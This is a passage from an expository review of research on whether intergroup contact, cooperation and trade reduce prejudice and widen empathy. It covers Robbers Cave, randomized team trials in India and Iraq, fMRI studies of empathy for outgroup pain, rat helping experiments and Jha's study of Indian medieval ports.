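Paolini and colleagues expected this because people who can leave after a bad first meeting never get the chance to correct their impression. Suppose that four out of five encounters with an outgroup are pleasant. If people leave for good after a bad first meeting, 20 in every 100 will keep an impression based on one unpleasant person. If everyone has to meet ten members of the group, fewer than 1 in 100 will have mostly bad experiences. This difference arises even though nobody in the example is biased. If this explanation is right, contact is safer in schools and workplaces, where people have to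 keep meeting, than at parties.

Most people report much more good contact than bad, so the total effect of good contact may still be larger. Van Assche, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *Intergroup Contact Is Reliably Associated With Reduced Prejudice*, found the opposite asymmetry, with stronger links for positive than for negative contact. They used only studies that also measured threat or discrimination, which might explain the disagreement.

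Selection affects this research too, because a prejudiced person may remember an ordinary conversation as hostile or may provoke hostility. Friehs and colleagues found that the apparent effect of negative contact on later attitudes also disappeared under the stricter models. Most of the experiments on negative contact that Paolini and colleagues describe involve indirect experience of outgroup members, not actual meetings.

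### Contact among people who feel threatened

Intergroup contact would be of little use against prejudice if it worked only on people already at ease with outsiders. Van Assche and colleagues tested this possibility with data from 63,945 people in 19 countries, including South Africa, Lebanon and Malaysia. They expected contact to be linked to better attitudes only among people who saw the outgroup as little threat to their jobs, political power or values.

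The standardised association between contact and positive attitudes was about as strong among people who perceived a lot of threat (0.19) as among those who perceived little (0.18). It was 0.23 among people who reported much discrimination against themselves or their group and 0.20 among those who reported little. The high-threat group scored well above the midpoint of the scale, but the high-discrimination group scored only slightly above it, so the second comparison provides weaker evidence about people who face severe discrimination.

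These findings don't show that arranging contact for threatened people would improve their attitudes. Most of the data came from people surveyed only once, and those who felt threatened but had contact anyway may have been unusual. In 11 studies, Van Assche and colleagues could follow people over time, and contact predicted lower prejudice later. But they adjusted only for each person's earlier attitude, as in the traditional panel model, so the difference between Anna and Ben could also produce this result.

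### What surveys can and cannot establish

The newer panel studies are weaker evidence against contact than they may seem. If a close friendship at primary school made Anna warmer towards immigrants, the effect is already part of her usual level of warmth when she joins a panel at 40, and the analyst counts it as a stable difference between her and other respondents. Panels also provide little evidence about people whose contact never changes. Sengupta and colleagues accept that an immersive experience, such as moving into a diverse university residence, might still change people's views. They also note that they chose the one-year gap between surveys for convenience. If the effects of contact last a few weeks or take a decade to appear, a yearly survey could miss them.

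On the other hand, a within-person effect need not be causal, because something else may change in the same year. A woman who takes a job in a big city may gain both foreign colleagues and more liberal friends, and it may be the friends who change her mind.

Surveys can cover real friendships, which experiments cannot, because researchers can assign people to meet but not to become close over ten years. In the 2006 analysis, friendship had a somewhat stronger negative association with prejudice (−0.246) than other measures of contact did (−0.212). Friendship is thus the type of contact most likely to widen concern, but also the type for which selection is hardest to rule out, because people choose their friends.

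Nearly all these surveys also measure attitudes rather than concern, though the two may be related. Sengupta and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people who said they would act for a minority's rights also tended to donate more of a possible payment to that cause. This does not show that contact made them generous, which would require researchers to decide who has contact and then observe who gives.

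## Field experiments on shared goals

In the summer of 1954, the year Allport published his conditions for successful contact, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran an experiment at a boys' summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. They wanted to learn what happens when two hostile groups need each other's help, so they first set out to create two such groups.

### How the boys became enemies

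In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) describe carefully selecting boys of about eleven or twelve who did well at school, came from stable middle-class families in the same city and had never met. If these boys came to hate each other, poverty, religion or an old grudge could not be the cause. The staff divided them into two groups and kept the groups apart at first. Each group faced tasks that needed all its members' help, and soon had leaders, rules and a name. One was called the Rattlers and the other the Eagles.

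The staff then held a tournament, which included tug-of-war, tent-pitching and singing, with prizes for the winning group only. The boys began to insult each other, fight and raid each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag. Within each group, working for a common goal brought boys who had arrived as strangers closer together. When the staff took them all to a crowded public beach, the boys played almost entirely within their own groups and took little notice of anyone else.

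### Why eating together did not help

Before trying joint tasks, the staff tested whether the groups would get on better if they just spent time together. Over two days they arranged seven occasions, including meals, films and setting off firecrackers on the Fourth of July. The boys could sit wherever they liked, and they sat with their own group. When a Rattler noticed that the pencils at one session were "Eagle" brand, he dropped his, and most of the other Rattlers did the same. The last occasion, a lunch, ended with the groups throwing rolls and mashed potatoes at each other.

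Sherif concluded in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that enjoying an activity alongside an outgroup does not make people like that group if the two are already on bad terms. But this was a harsh test of contact, because the boys had no common goal or reason to cooperate, and the staff deliberately walked away each time, so no adult encouraged them to mix. Allport would also have expected contact to fail under these conditions.

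### Jobs that needed both groups

Sherif's remedy was to introduce superordinate goals, his term for goals that both groups badly want but neither can reach alone. The staff began with drinking water. They shut a valve at the camp's tank, put boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. Then they told the boys that the supply had failed and asked for volunteers. Search parties from both groups inspected the pipeline and met at the tank, where they took turns pulling out the sacking for three quarters of an hour. When water finally came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had not brought their canteens. At supper that evening the boys threw food at each other again.

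The staff next offered to show *Treasure Island*, but said the camp could not pay the whole $15 for it. The boys agreed that each group would contribute $3.50. This meant 39 cents from each of the nine Eagles and about 31 cents from each of the eleven Rattlers, but the boys considered it fair because they still thought of themselves as two sides, even while cooperating.

The biggest change came on a camping trip. When the driver was leaving to fetch lunch, he pretended that the truck would not start. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to the bumper and pulled, at first mostly with one group on each end. On the second attempt they mixed. The leading Eagles had decided against cooking with the Rattlers, but the food came in bulk, including an eight-pound can of uncut meat, and boys from both groups were soon preparing it together while still arguing about whether they should. When the driver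 staged another breakdown before supper, they pulled in mixed teams from the start.

The staff asked the boys who their friends were and whom they disliked, once after the tournament and again at the end of the camp. The boys also rated the other group on traits taken from their own insults and compliments.

| Measure | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, end of camp |
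|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of friendship choices that went to the other group | 6% | 36% | 8% | 23% |
| Share of "most disliked" choices that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47% |
| Share of ratings of the other group that were unfavourable | 53% | 5% | 77% | 23% |

If the boys had chosen friends without regard to group, the Rattlers would have made 47% of their choices from the Eagles, and the Eagles 58% of theirs from the Rattlers. The boundary between the groups had therefore weakened but not disappeared. Mason, who had gained from the rivalry by becoming the Eagles' leader during the tournament, kept urging his group to do things without the Rattlers, but the other boys listened to him less and less.

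The Rattlers had won $5 in a contest while the groups were still enemies. On the bus ride home they spent it on malted milk for all twenty boys, though several of them knew it would have paid for everything the Rattlers wanted. This is better evidence of non-instrumental concern than any rating, because the camp was over and the Rattlers no longer needed the Eagles for anything. But everyone could see their generosity, and some of the boys expected to meet again.

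### What the staff did

The psychologist and writer Gina Perry interviewed some of the boys decades later and studied the experimenters' notes. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that the staff supplied the matches for burning flags, adjusted scores to increase the rivalry and allowed the food fights until the camp's cooks threatened to quit. Sherif's assistant O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he expected them to be more competitive. He also told Perry that the staff "deliberately let [the Eagles] win" because some were homesick and might have gone home after a defeat. The social psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that the staff were a third group at the camp, and the most powerful one.

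Sherif's 1953 camp in New York State is a more serious problem for his theory. The boys made friends before the staff divided them into teams, and they resented being separated. When one team won a game, it congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, and a senior counsellor called the winners "soft". As time ran out, staff members pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other. One of their colleagues criticised this to Perry, saying that in an experiment "you don't push the rat". Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and one boy found a notebook full of observations about them all. The experiment never reached the reconciliation stage, and Sherif wrote it off as a failure.

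In his paper on superordinate goals, Sherif lists the 1953 camp and refers readers to an article about it, but he draws his conclusions only from the 1949 and 1954 camps. Those conclusions leave out that two competing teams of similar boys did not become enemies in 1953. One possible reason is that these boys already knew each other as individuals, but the 1953 and 1954 camps differed in other ways too.

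These criticisms are most damaging to the claim that competition by itself produces hostility. The evidence that joint tasks reduce hostility has a different weakness. It comes from one camp of twenty boys, with no comparison group. The staff stopped provoking the boys when they introduced the tasks, and Perry writes that everyone was relieved, so the groups might have made peace within a week without the tasks. To rule this out, researchers have to assign some people to cooperate with outsiders and others not to, as several economists and political scientists have since done.

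### Teammates and opponents

In a trial published in 2020, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian amateur footballers who had fled the Islamic State in northern Iraq either to all-Christian teams or to teams that also had Muslim players. According to Lowe, six months after the trial ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims than those from the all-Christian teams.

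Lowe's trial, published in 2021, used cricket to compare the effects of having teammates and having opponents from other castes. He randomly assigned men in Indian villages to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and randomised which teams played each other. When the men later picked players for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players than men from single-caste teams did. Contact with opponents seemed to have a negative effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Opponents had also met and played on the same pitch, so being on the same side seems to add something beyond contact alone.

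Lowe also paid some men for their team's performance and others for their own. Individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete, although a batsman still needed his partner to run when he did. The type of pay made little difference to the effects of having teammates from other castes. Allport's condition of cooperation may therefore not require that people's rewards depend on each other, at least in a team that wants to win.

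Some benefits of being on a team had nothing to do with caste. Lowe had the men play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount grows before it arrives, and the recipient decides how much to return. Men from single-caste teams sent more than men who had not played in the league, whatever the recipient's caste. If Lowe had compared the mixed teams only with men who had not played, he might have mistaken an effect of belonging to a team for an effect of contact between castes.

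### How closely people have to work together

Arkadev Ghosh's 2023 study of a factory in West Bengal, India, bears most directly on what coordination adds to proximity. He randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that also had Muslim members. Some teams did assembly-line-style work, in which members had to keep adjusting to one another. Others did jobs that needed little coordination, so members could work side by side without paying each other much attention.

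In jobs that needed little coordination, mixing Hindu and Muslim workers did not reduce output, but it did little to improve the Hindus' attitudes towards Muslims. In jobs that needed close coordination, mixed teams produced less than all-Hindu teams, but the Hindus' attitudes improved. A manager who considered only output would therefore mix workers in the low-coordination jobs and get little of the social benefit.

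This resembles Robbers Cave, where the boys ignored or insulted each other at meals but had to talk when the truck would not start. People who have to coordinate cannot avoid each other, and they find out whether the others are competent and reliable. According to the alliance hypothesis, they also get evidence of who is on their side. Ghosh's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and assembly-line work may differ from the other jobs in more than coordination. But the results are evidence against the idea that contact has to go smoothly to improve attitudes.

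### Having an equal say

The boys at Robbers Cave had equal standing, so the experiment could not show whether equality matters. Greene and colleagues (2024) varied partners' standing in Mexico, where they asked supporters of rival parties to work together online for ten minutes. The pairs answered trivia questions and discussed whether citizens value friendship or professional success more. The researchers told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally towards their reward, and others that only one partner's answers would count.

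Greene and colleagues found that both versions made people more tolerant of the rival party's supporters straight afterwards, with no apparent difference by status, but only the equal-status version had a lasting effect. Lowe suggests that Allport's conditions may matter more for how long the change lasts than for how much contact changes people at first.

### Living and learning side by side

An army is a strong test of whether coordination and shared goals are enough to produce large effects. In 2017 Finseraas and Kotsadam published a trial of the Norwegian boot camp, where soldiers were assigned to rooms at random. Soldiers who lived with members of ethnic minorities watched their roommates work hard and came to think better of immigrants' work ethic. They did not become more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live, and their views on whether immigrants should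 have the same welfare rights did not change.

Dahl and colleagues (2021) used the same setting to study men who shared rooms with women. These men held more egalitarian views about gender at the end of boot camp, but the difference had disappeared six months later. The Norwegian results therefore do not support the idea that contact that closely meets Allport's conditions produces a large or lasting change.

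Elwert and colleagues (2023) also found disappointing results in Hungarian schools. They randomly assigned seats to more than two thousand pupils, some of whom sat next to a classmate from the Roma minority or of the other sex. Deskmates had spent several hundred hours together by the time the researchers measured the outcomes. Sharing a desk with a Roma pupil had no detectable effect on friendships with Roma or discrimination against them. Sharing one with a pupil of the other sex did not change beliefs about that sex's abilities.

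One explanation is that deskmates can sit together all year without depending on each other, like the workers in Ghosh's low-coordination jobs. Another is that the comparison pupils had contact too, since they could still play with Roma classmates at break, so the trial measures only the added effect of sharing a desk. Elwert and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. Year groups that happened to have more Roma pupils had more friendships between Roma and other children, although no less discrimination. The Norwegian trials may have the same problem, since soldiers without a minority roommate could still train alongside minority soldiers.

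Gautam Rao's *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019) compares mixed classes with unmixed ones and finds much larger effects. From 2007, a policy change forced many private schools in Delhi to admit a quota of poor children. New year groups became mixed while older pupils in the same schools still had only wealthy classmates, so Rao could compare wealthy children in the two groups, and also include children at schools the policy did not affect. This was a natural experiment rather than a randomised trial, but families had little chance to choose whether their children were in mixed classes.

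Rao measured the wealthy pupils' behaviour as well as their attitudes. Those with poor classmates gave away more money in dictator games and were more likely to volunteer for charity at school. When they chose partners for a relay race with a cash prize, they were less likely to reject a poor child in favour of a slower wealthy one. Having poor classmates had little effect on their marks, and any effect tended to be slightly negative. Some schools had formed study groups in alphabetical order, so chance determined which rich and poor children worked together. Rao used these groups to study personal interaction between them and found that it was an important part of the explanation for the effects.

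These results are among the best signs that contact can increase non-instrumental concern, because recipients in a dictator game cannot repay the giver. However, the wealthy pupils became more generous to both rich and poor recipients, so they may have learnt to share more in general without coming to care about the poor in particular. The pupils were young children who spent years together, which may be why the change went further than it did among soldiers who spent eight weeks together.

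Seeing outsiders without dealing with them can have the opposite effect. In an experiment published in 2014, Ryan Enos arranged for pairs of Spanish speakers to wait at railway stations in mostly white suburbs of Boston and take the same trains every day. After a few days, the white commuters who had encountered them were more opposed to immigration than commuters elsewhere. The two groups had no common goal and no reason to speak. This was hardly contact by Pettigrew and Tropp's definition, but many people have this kind of encounter when a neighbourhood begins to change.

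Enos's commuters differed from Ghosh's workers and Lowe's cricketers in many ways besides not cooperating. Better evidence that working together matters therefore comes from comparisons within a single trial, between teammates and opponents or between jobs that need more and less coordination.

### How far the change spreads

In Mousa's trial, the change reached beyond the team but not much beyond football. Christians from mixed teams were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award. But Mousa found no detectable effect on whether they went to a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, attended a social event for both religions, or donated to an organisation that served both communities. Donating is the outcome closest to concern for others for their own sake, and it did not detectably increase, even though the players were willing to train with Muslims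 six months later.

Lowe's cricketers also befriended and traded with men from other castes who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker than the effects on their choice of players. All of these men came from the same village, so the results do not show whether a cricketer would treat a stranger from another caste any better.

People may generalise too little from contact because they have met too few outsiders. A Hindu who gets on well with one Muslim can treat him as an exception, which is harder after getting on well with six. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this by randomly assigning Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those who kept the same partner formed more social and economic ties, but only those who met several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed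 how the Hindus behaved towards Muslims they had not met.

This suggests a trade-off. Six days with one person is enough time to start a friendship, and people might make sacrifices for a friend, whereas meeting six people in six days gives better evidence about their group but hardly any time to come to care about one of them. A longer arrangement might achieve both, as the Delhi classrooms may have done, since a pupil there could know several poor children for years.

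More contact is not always better, even when it is cooperative. Ghosh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 412 adolescent boys in West Bengal to a comparison group or to two-week camps, in teams of five Hindus and five Muslims or eight Hindus and two Muslims. Boys with more teammates of the other religion were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger from that religion, and most of this difference came from the Hindus. They may have tired of mixing, or a team split equally may feel more like two rival groups than a team with a small minority does.

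Nevertheless, the camps as a whole improved relations by 0.15σ among Hindus and 0.1σ among Muslims compared with no camp, and the additional friendships between Hindus and Muslims lasted at least a year. The researchers found some evidence that lectures on an inclusive idea of the Indian nation had helped, while singing and dancing in unison seemed to have little effect. A shared identity might therefore extend the boys' goodwill to people they had never met, which a shared task alone has rarely done in these trials.

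## Laboratory studies that measure empathy itself

Researchers running field trials mostly record friendships, choices of teammates and opinions, so they rarely learn whether contact makes people mind more when an outsider gets hurt. In the laboratory they can test this more directly by having people watch strangers in pain. Many use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow in the brain. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex become more active when people see someone in pain. Both regions also respond to a person's own pain, so researchers treat this activity as a sign of empathy. It is typically weaker when the sufferer belongs to an outgroup.

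### Kindness from an outsider

Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016), in *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, tested whether an unexpected kindness from an outsider would strengthen this response. They recruited 40 young Swiss men, 38 of whom gave usable data. The outgroup was people of Balkan descent, a large minority in Switzerland whose presence is politically disputed.

Each participant first lay in the scanner and watched a Swiss man and a Balkan man receive painful shocks to the hand, 18 times each. The participants' left anterior insula responded more to the Swiss man's pain.

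Next, the participant himself expected shocks. In each of 20 trials, another man could give up five Swiss francs to cancel the participant's shock. This potential helper had a typical Balkan name for half of the participants and a typical Swiss name for the other half. The potential helpers were working with the researchers, who arranged for every participant to escape the shock in 15 of the 20 trials, so the two groups' experiences differed only in the helper's name.

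Finally, the participant watched two new men, one Swiss and one Balkan, receive shocks. Among participants with a Balkan helper, the left insula responded more strongly to a Balkan man's pain than it had before, while those with a Swiss helper showed no detectable change. Since the man in pain was not the man who had helped, the effect had spread to at least one other member of the outgroup.

Hein and colleagues explained the change as a result of surprise. Learning theorists call the difference between what people expect and what happens a prediction error, and people learn more when it is larger. The researchers calculated the learning signal in each trial as

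learning signal = 0.3 × (outcome − expectation)

The outcome was 54 if the man helped and 6 if he did not, which were the ends of the scale on which participants had rated the two groups beforehand. Each participant's rating of the helper's group served as his first expectation. If he rated Balkan people at 24, the first act of help from a Balkan man produces a signal of 0.3 × 30 = 9, which raises his expectation to 33, and the second produces a signal of 0.3 × 21 = 6.3. If he rated Swiss people at 39, the first act of help from a Swiss man produces a signal of only 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. Help should therefore change people most when it comes early and from someone they expected little from.

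The scans were consistent with this account. Participants whose brains tracked the prediction errors more strongly later showed a larger change in their response to Balkan people's pain, and warmer feelings towards the helper seemed to explain this link. The first five trials, which included about four acts of help on average, accounted for 62.5% of the variation between participants in how much their response changed. When Hein and colleagues examined single acts of help, only the first two predicted the change. They caution against taking the number two literally, and the 62.5% is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 men.

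The helper gave up money he could have kept, whereas a farmer who sells to a grocer does so for profit. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of receiving a sacrifice than about the effect of ordinary trade. In *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias*, Bischofberger, Saulin and colleagues (2025) found that earning money had less effect when no kindness was involved. In their preregistered online study, 47 Germans moved a figure on a screen towards or away from a symbol that stood for a Chinese person, and usually earned five cents for moving closer. They became readier to approach, but their average impression of Chinese people hardly changed (from 3.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale).

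### From a brain signal to a sacrifice

The insula responds to more than other people's pain. Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues (2021) pooled fMRI studies and found that it was more reliably active when people thought about outgroup members than about their own group, which they attribute to its role in noticing things that matter. A Swiss man who has just depended on a Balkan stranger to escape pain has reason to pay more attention to the next Balkan person he meets, whether or not he feels sorrier for him. Hein and colleagues found that participants with a stronger insula response scored higher on an empathic concern questionnaire, but the correlation was 0.39, so the two measures shared only about 15% of their variation.

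*The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes an earlier experiment by Hein and others, in which sports fans whose left insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain were also more willing to take on some of that pain themselves. This makes it more likely that the insula response has something to do with concern. But the fans' responses differed to begin with, and nobody had changed them through contact.

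In the 2016 experiment, participants had no chance to help anyone, and the cover story prevented the researchers from repeating the empathy test later. It is therefore unknown whether the men would have paid five francs to spare a Balkan stranger, or whether the change lasted until the next day. Bischofberger and colleagues ended their study with a dictator game but did not analyse it, because each participant played only once, with a member of whichever group he or she had approached more.

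### Learning empathy by watching others

People may also pick up empathy for someone they have never met. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), young women in Beijing watched videos of a stranger receiving painful shocks to the hand. Before rating how bad she felt about a video, each participant saw a rating that supposedly came from another woman. The researchers had made up these ratings, setting them consistently higher than the participant's own earlier ratings in one group and consistently lower in the other.

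Participants' empathy moved towards the ratings they saw, and the change carried over to a new person in pain whom nobody else had rated. The result held in two further samples, one in which participants sat alone and one in which they no longer had to guess the other woman's rating. When the ratings supposedly came from a computer, participants learnt to predict them just as well but changed their own feelings less. The four samples had 215 usable participants in total, and the replications make this finding more secure than the one about Balkan helpers.

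The evidence about helping is weaker. In the first sample, women who had seen high ratings increased the time they said they would spend comforting the person in pain from 20.8 to 26.1 minutes. But women who had seen low ratings also increased theirs, from 24.7 to 26.5 minutes, so the two groups ended up offering almost the same time. The women were also only stating their intentions, and none of the experiments tested empathy across group boundaries. If the effect extends to outgroups, Allport's fourth condition, support from authorities or custom, could work through empathy, since people might learn to feel for outsiders by seeing that those around them do.

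Reading a short message may not be enough to increase empathy. Hasson and colleagues found that a few sentences presenting empathy as unlimited increased empathy for outgroup members, but a 2025 paper that retested such messages gives its result in its title, *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*.

### Everyday exposure

Cao and colleagues (2015) studied contact outside the laboratory among Chinese students who had arrived in Australia between six months and five years earlier. They asked the students how much contact they had with people of other races in various settings, and scanned their brains while they watched videos of people receiving painful or harmless touch. The anterior cingulate cortex responded more to the pain of Chinese people than to that of people of another race. Its response to other-race pain was stronger in students who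 reported more contact.

The association did not depend on close relationships. Ross Cunnington, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the overall level of everyday experience with other-race people mattered, and that the brain adapts to respond most to the people a person typically sees. In survey research, by contrast, friendship has a stronger association with low prejudice than other kinds of contact. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the Boston commuters, who became more opposed to immigration after sharing a platform with Spanish speakers for a few days. Attitudes and neural responses may change in different ways, or familiarity may take months to develop.

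Cao and colleagues scanned each student once, so they could not rule out self-selection. Students who had seen thousands of European faces might also have become better at recognising pain in them without caring more about the people. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes an experiment by Li and Han in which people needed less visual detail to see pain in a face of their own race.

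Other findings conflict. Ellwood (2022) reports in *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases* that white students who had spent a long time in China responded more to pain on Asian faces than on white ones. Contreras-Huerta, Hielscher and colleagues (2014) concluded that intergroup relationships do not reduce racial bias in neural responses to pain. The bias did shrink in experiments where researchers changed the groups instead of measuring past contact. Sheng and Han put people of another race on the participant's own team and recorded stronger brain responses to their pain, and *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* reports a similar effect from arbitrary groups. The alliance hypothesis would predict these results, which suggest that being on the same side can matter even without long familiarity.

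### Rats that free strangers

Unlike with children, researchers can decide whom a rat grows up with. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, placed a white Sprague-Dawley rat in an arena with another rat shut in a clear plastic tube, whose door opened only from the outside. If the free rat had not opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenter opened it halfway. Each pair spent an hour a day in the arena for 12 days. The researchers counted a rat as an opener if it freed the other at least three times, including on two consecutive days. Some of the trapped rats were from the black-and-white Long-Evans strain.

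| Companions of the free white rat | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| A white rat | Its cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| A white rat | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| A white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white rat | Its cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A black-and-white rat for two weeks, then a white rat | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
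| Black-and-white rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

After two weeks with one black-and-white rat, most white rats later freed others of that strain. But in Chakraborty's trial with Hindu workers, six days of contact with one Muslim did not change their beliefs about Muslims in general. Rats seem to sort strangers by whether they look, smell or sound like a former companion, and to have fewer ways than people do of deciding that the companion was an exception.

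The last two rows come from cross-fostering, in which researchers move newborn animals to another mother. The white pups joined black-and-white litters within about a day of birth and grew up without other white rats, apart from a white littermate in the first days. As adults, most of them freed black-and-white strangers, but only one freed a white stranger of its own strain. That rat was the only one that had spent time with another white rat after its eyes opened. This is evidence that strain matters to rats only because they normally grow up with their own, and not because they have an inborn preference for genetically similar animals.

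The groups were small, however. If one more of the eight fostered rats had freed a white stranger, the difference between the last two rows would no longer have been statistically significant. Fostered rats were also more anxious and took longer to start opening the door, and the study had no comparison group of white pups moved to a different white mother. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review, found seven studies of strain or familiarity, four of which reported a difference in helping or sharing. In one, adult rats favoured their own strain but adolescents did not.

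It is also unclear which effect of living together mattered. The researchers paired rats that had never met, and most were asleep in a huddle within the hour, so the white rats gained a warm companion as well as familiarity with the other strain. Spending an hour a day near a trapped black-and-white rat did not lead many white rats to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think that the rats opened the door to end the other's distress. They cite their earlier experiments as evidence that the rats were not seeking company, although the freed rat did stay in the arena for the rest of the hour. Opening the door required little of the rat, so the experiment does not show how much a rat would give up for a stranger.

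Anxiety seems to interfere with helping. Among the rats that opened the door, those that had spent more time in the corners of an empty arena, a sign of anxiety, began opening it later. *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* found that people felt less empathy for outgroup members in pain after seeing alarming images, but showed no bias when they had not been frightened. These results support the idea that anxiety has to fall before empathy can grow, though none of the experiments used contact to reduce anxiety.

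### Pleasure at a rival's pain

People sometimes respond to an outsider's suffering with pleasure rather than indifference. Mina Cikara and colleagues scanned keen baseball fans while they watched plays by their favourite team, its rival and neutral teams. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, the fans enjoyed seeing the rival fail even against a neutral team. The rival's failures also increased activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards. In the earlier experiment by Hein and others, part of the striatum was also more active when a fan of another team received painful shocks.

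In one experiment in *Your Pain Pleases Others*, people felt more schadenfreude, or pleasure in another's misfortune, when they were competing than when they were cooperating or independent of each other. The finding fits Robbers Cave, where the boys became hostile to each other during a tournament. It is more direct evidence of the harm of competition than of the benefit of cooperation, because it does not establish that cooperating people feel less schadenfreude than independent people.

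Competing as a group may make it easier for people to harm others. In *Reduced self-referential neural response during intergroup competition predicts competitor harm*, Cikara and others proposed that people who act with a group think less about themselves in moral terms. They found that weaker self-related brain responses during team competition predicted harm to competitors. Competing as a mixed team could therefore increase members' empathy for one another and reduce their empathy for everyone else.

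### The gap between groups

In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) proposed that people's behaviour towards an outgroup depends less on their general empathy than on the gap between their empathy for the ingroup and for the outgroup, which the paper calls parochial empathy. On this account, a person's total empathy can rise while they treat outsiders worse, if the gap widens.

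Suppose that Clara scores 9 out of 10 for empathy with her own group and 5 for empathy with refugees, while David scores 6 and 5. Clara has more empathy in total and as much for refugees as David does, but the gap between her two scores is 4 and his is 1. On the parochial account, Clara should be less willing than David to help refugees and more willing to accept policies that let them come to harm.

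Bruneau and colleagues studied Americans' responses to Arabs, Hungarians' responses to refugees and Greeks' responses to Germans. In all three, people with more empathy for the outgroup tended to treat it better, while people with more empathy for their own group tended to treat the outgroup worse. These associations were separate, and both held after the researchers adjusted for general empathic concern. The agreement across three such different relationships is reassuring, but it does not show that reducing people's empathy for their own group would make them kinder to the outgroup. People who already feel threatened may both cling to their own group and turn against others.

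In *Minding the Gap*, short descriptions of individuals narrowed the empathy gap between groups by making group membership matter less, without raising empathy overall. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* argues instead for widening concern by strengthening empathy with distant people, on the grounds that bias is not a necessary part of empathy.

A gap can also close because people think worse of their own group. Zhou, Lindström and colleagues (2025), in *Learning reduces ingroup bias more with perceived losses than gains across cultures*, had 112 Swiss participants deal repeatedly with members of both groups. Some started each round with nothing and might receive five francs from the other player. Others started with ten francs and lost either five or all ten to the other player, so everyone ended the round with either nothing or five francs.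 The bias in favour of the ingroup persisted among those who could only gain. It disappeared among those who could lose, but only because they came to think less of their own group. Their impression of the outgroup did not improve and if anything fell slightly. These results concern impressions, but an empathy gap could close in the same way, and researchers who reported only the gap would then record a success although nobody cared more about outsiders.

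## Trade, markets and shared assets

The experiments on contact last for hours or weeks, but two groups can trade with each other for centuries. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu called commerce "a cure for the most destructive prejudices", because he thought that trade made people gentler. Scholars call this idea *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce. It combines three claims that could be true separately. Trade might make groups less likely to attack each other, it might make people fairer to strangers, or it might make them care about their trading partners. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, and peace alone is weak evidence for the third, since a shopkeeper who stays out of a riot against her suppliers may only want her deliveries to arrive.

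Even the claim that trade brings peace has obvious counterexamples. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, mentions the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe, trading minorities whose neighbours repeatedly attacked them. He therefore asks under what conditions trade keeps the peace.

### Why neighbours might spare a trading minority

Suppose a town contains locals and newcomers, and the newcomers can leave more easily because they have connections elsewhere. If both groups weave cloth, a strong local who attacks a newcomer can take his property and may also drive away a competitor. He gains less by attacking another local, who has nowhere else to go and will remain a competitor. Competition between groups thus gives people a reason to attack outsiders in particular.

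Suppose that newcomers ship the locals' cloth overseas. If the newcomers flee, the weavers lose their buyers. The two groups' work is complementary because each makes the other's more valuable, and in Jha's model this reduces the incentive for violence.

In the model, peace lasts only if two further conditions hold. First, the locals must be unable to copy or seize whatever makes the newcomers useful. They can seize land or machines and learn a craft, but they cannot steal a network of contacts in foreign ports. Second, the two groups must have a peaceful way to share the gains. A few rich traders without competitors are a tempting target in a bad year, when hungry people care more about what they can take today than about next year's trade.

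Muslim merchants in India's ports met all these conditions from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created the world's largest textile market, which non-Muslims could not enter. Hindus could copy Muslim networks overland by dividing a long route into short stages, but not at sea. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the trade, so the merchants competed with one another and Hindus got better prices.

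### Riots after the trade had gone

Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of Indian Ocean shipping by the early eighteenth century, so Jha could check whether peace outlasted the trade that had encouraged it. He used travellers' accounts and other historical sources to identify the medieval ports, then compared the number of Hindu-Muslim riots in those ports and in other towns between 1850 and 1950.

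| | Medieval ports | Towns with a natural harbour that never became medieval ports | All towns that were not medieval ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towns | 59 | 53 | 476 |
| Towns with at least one riot | 10% | 17% | 42% |
| Average number of riots | 0.14 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
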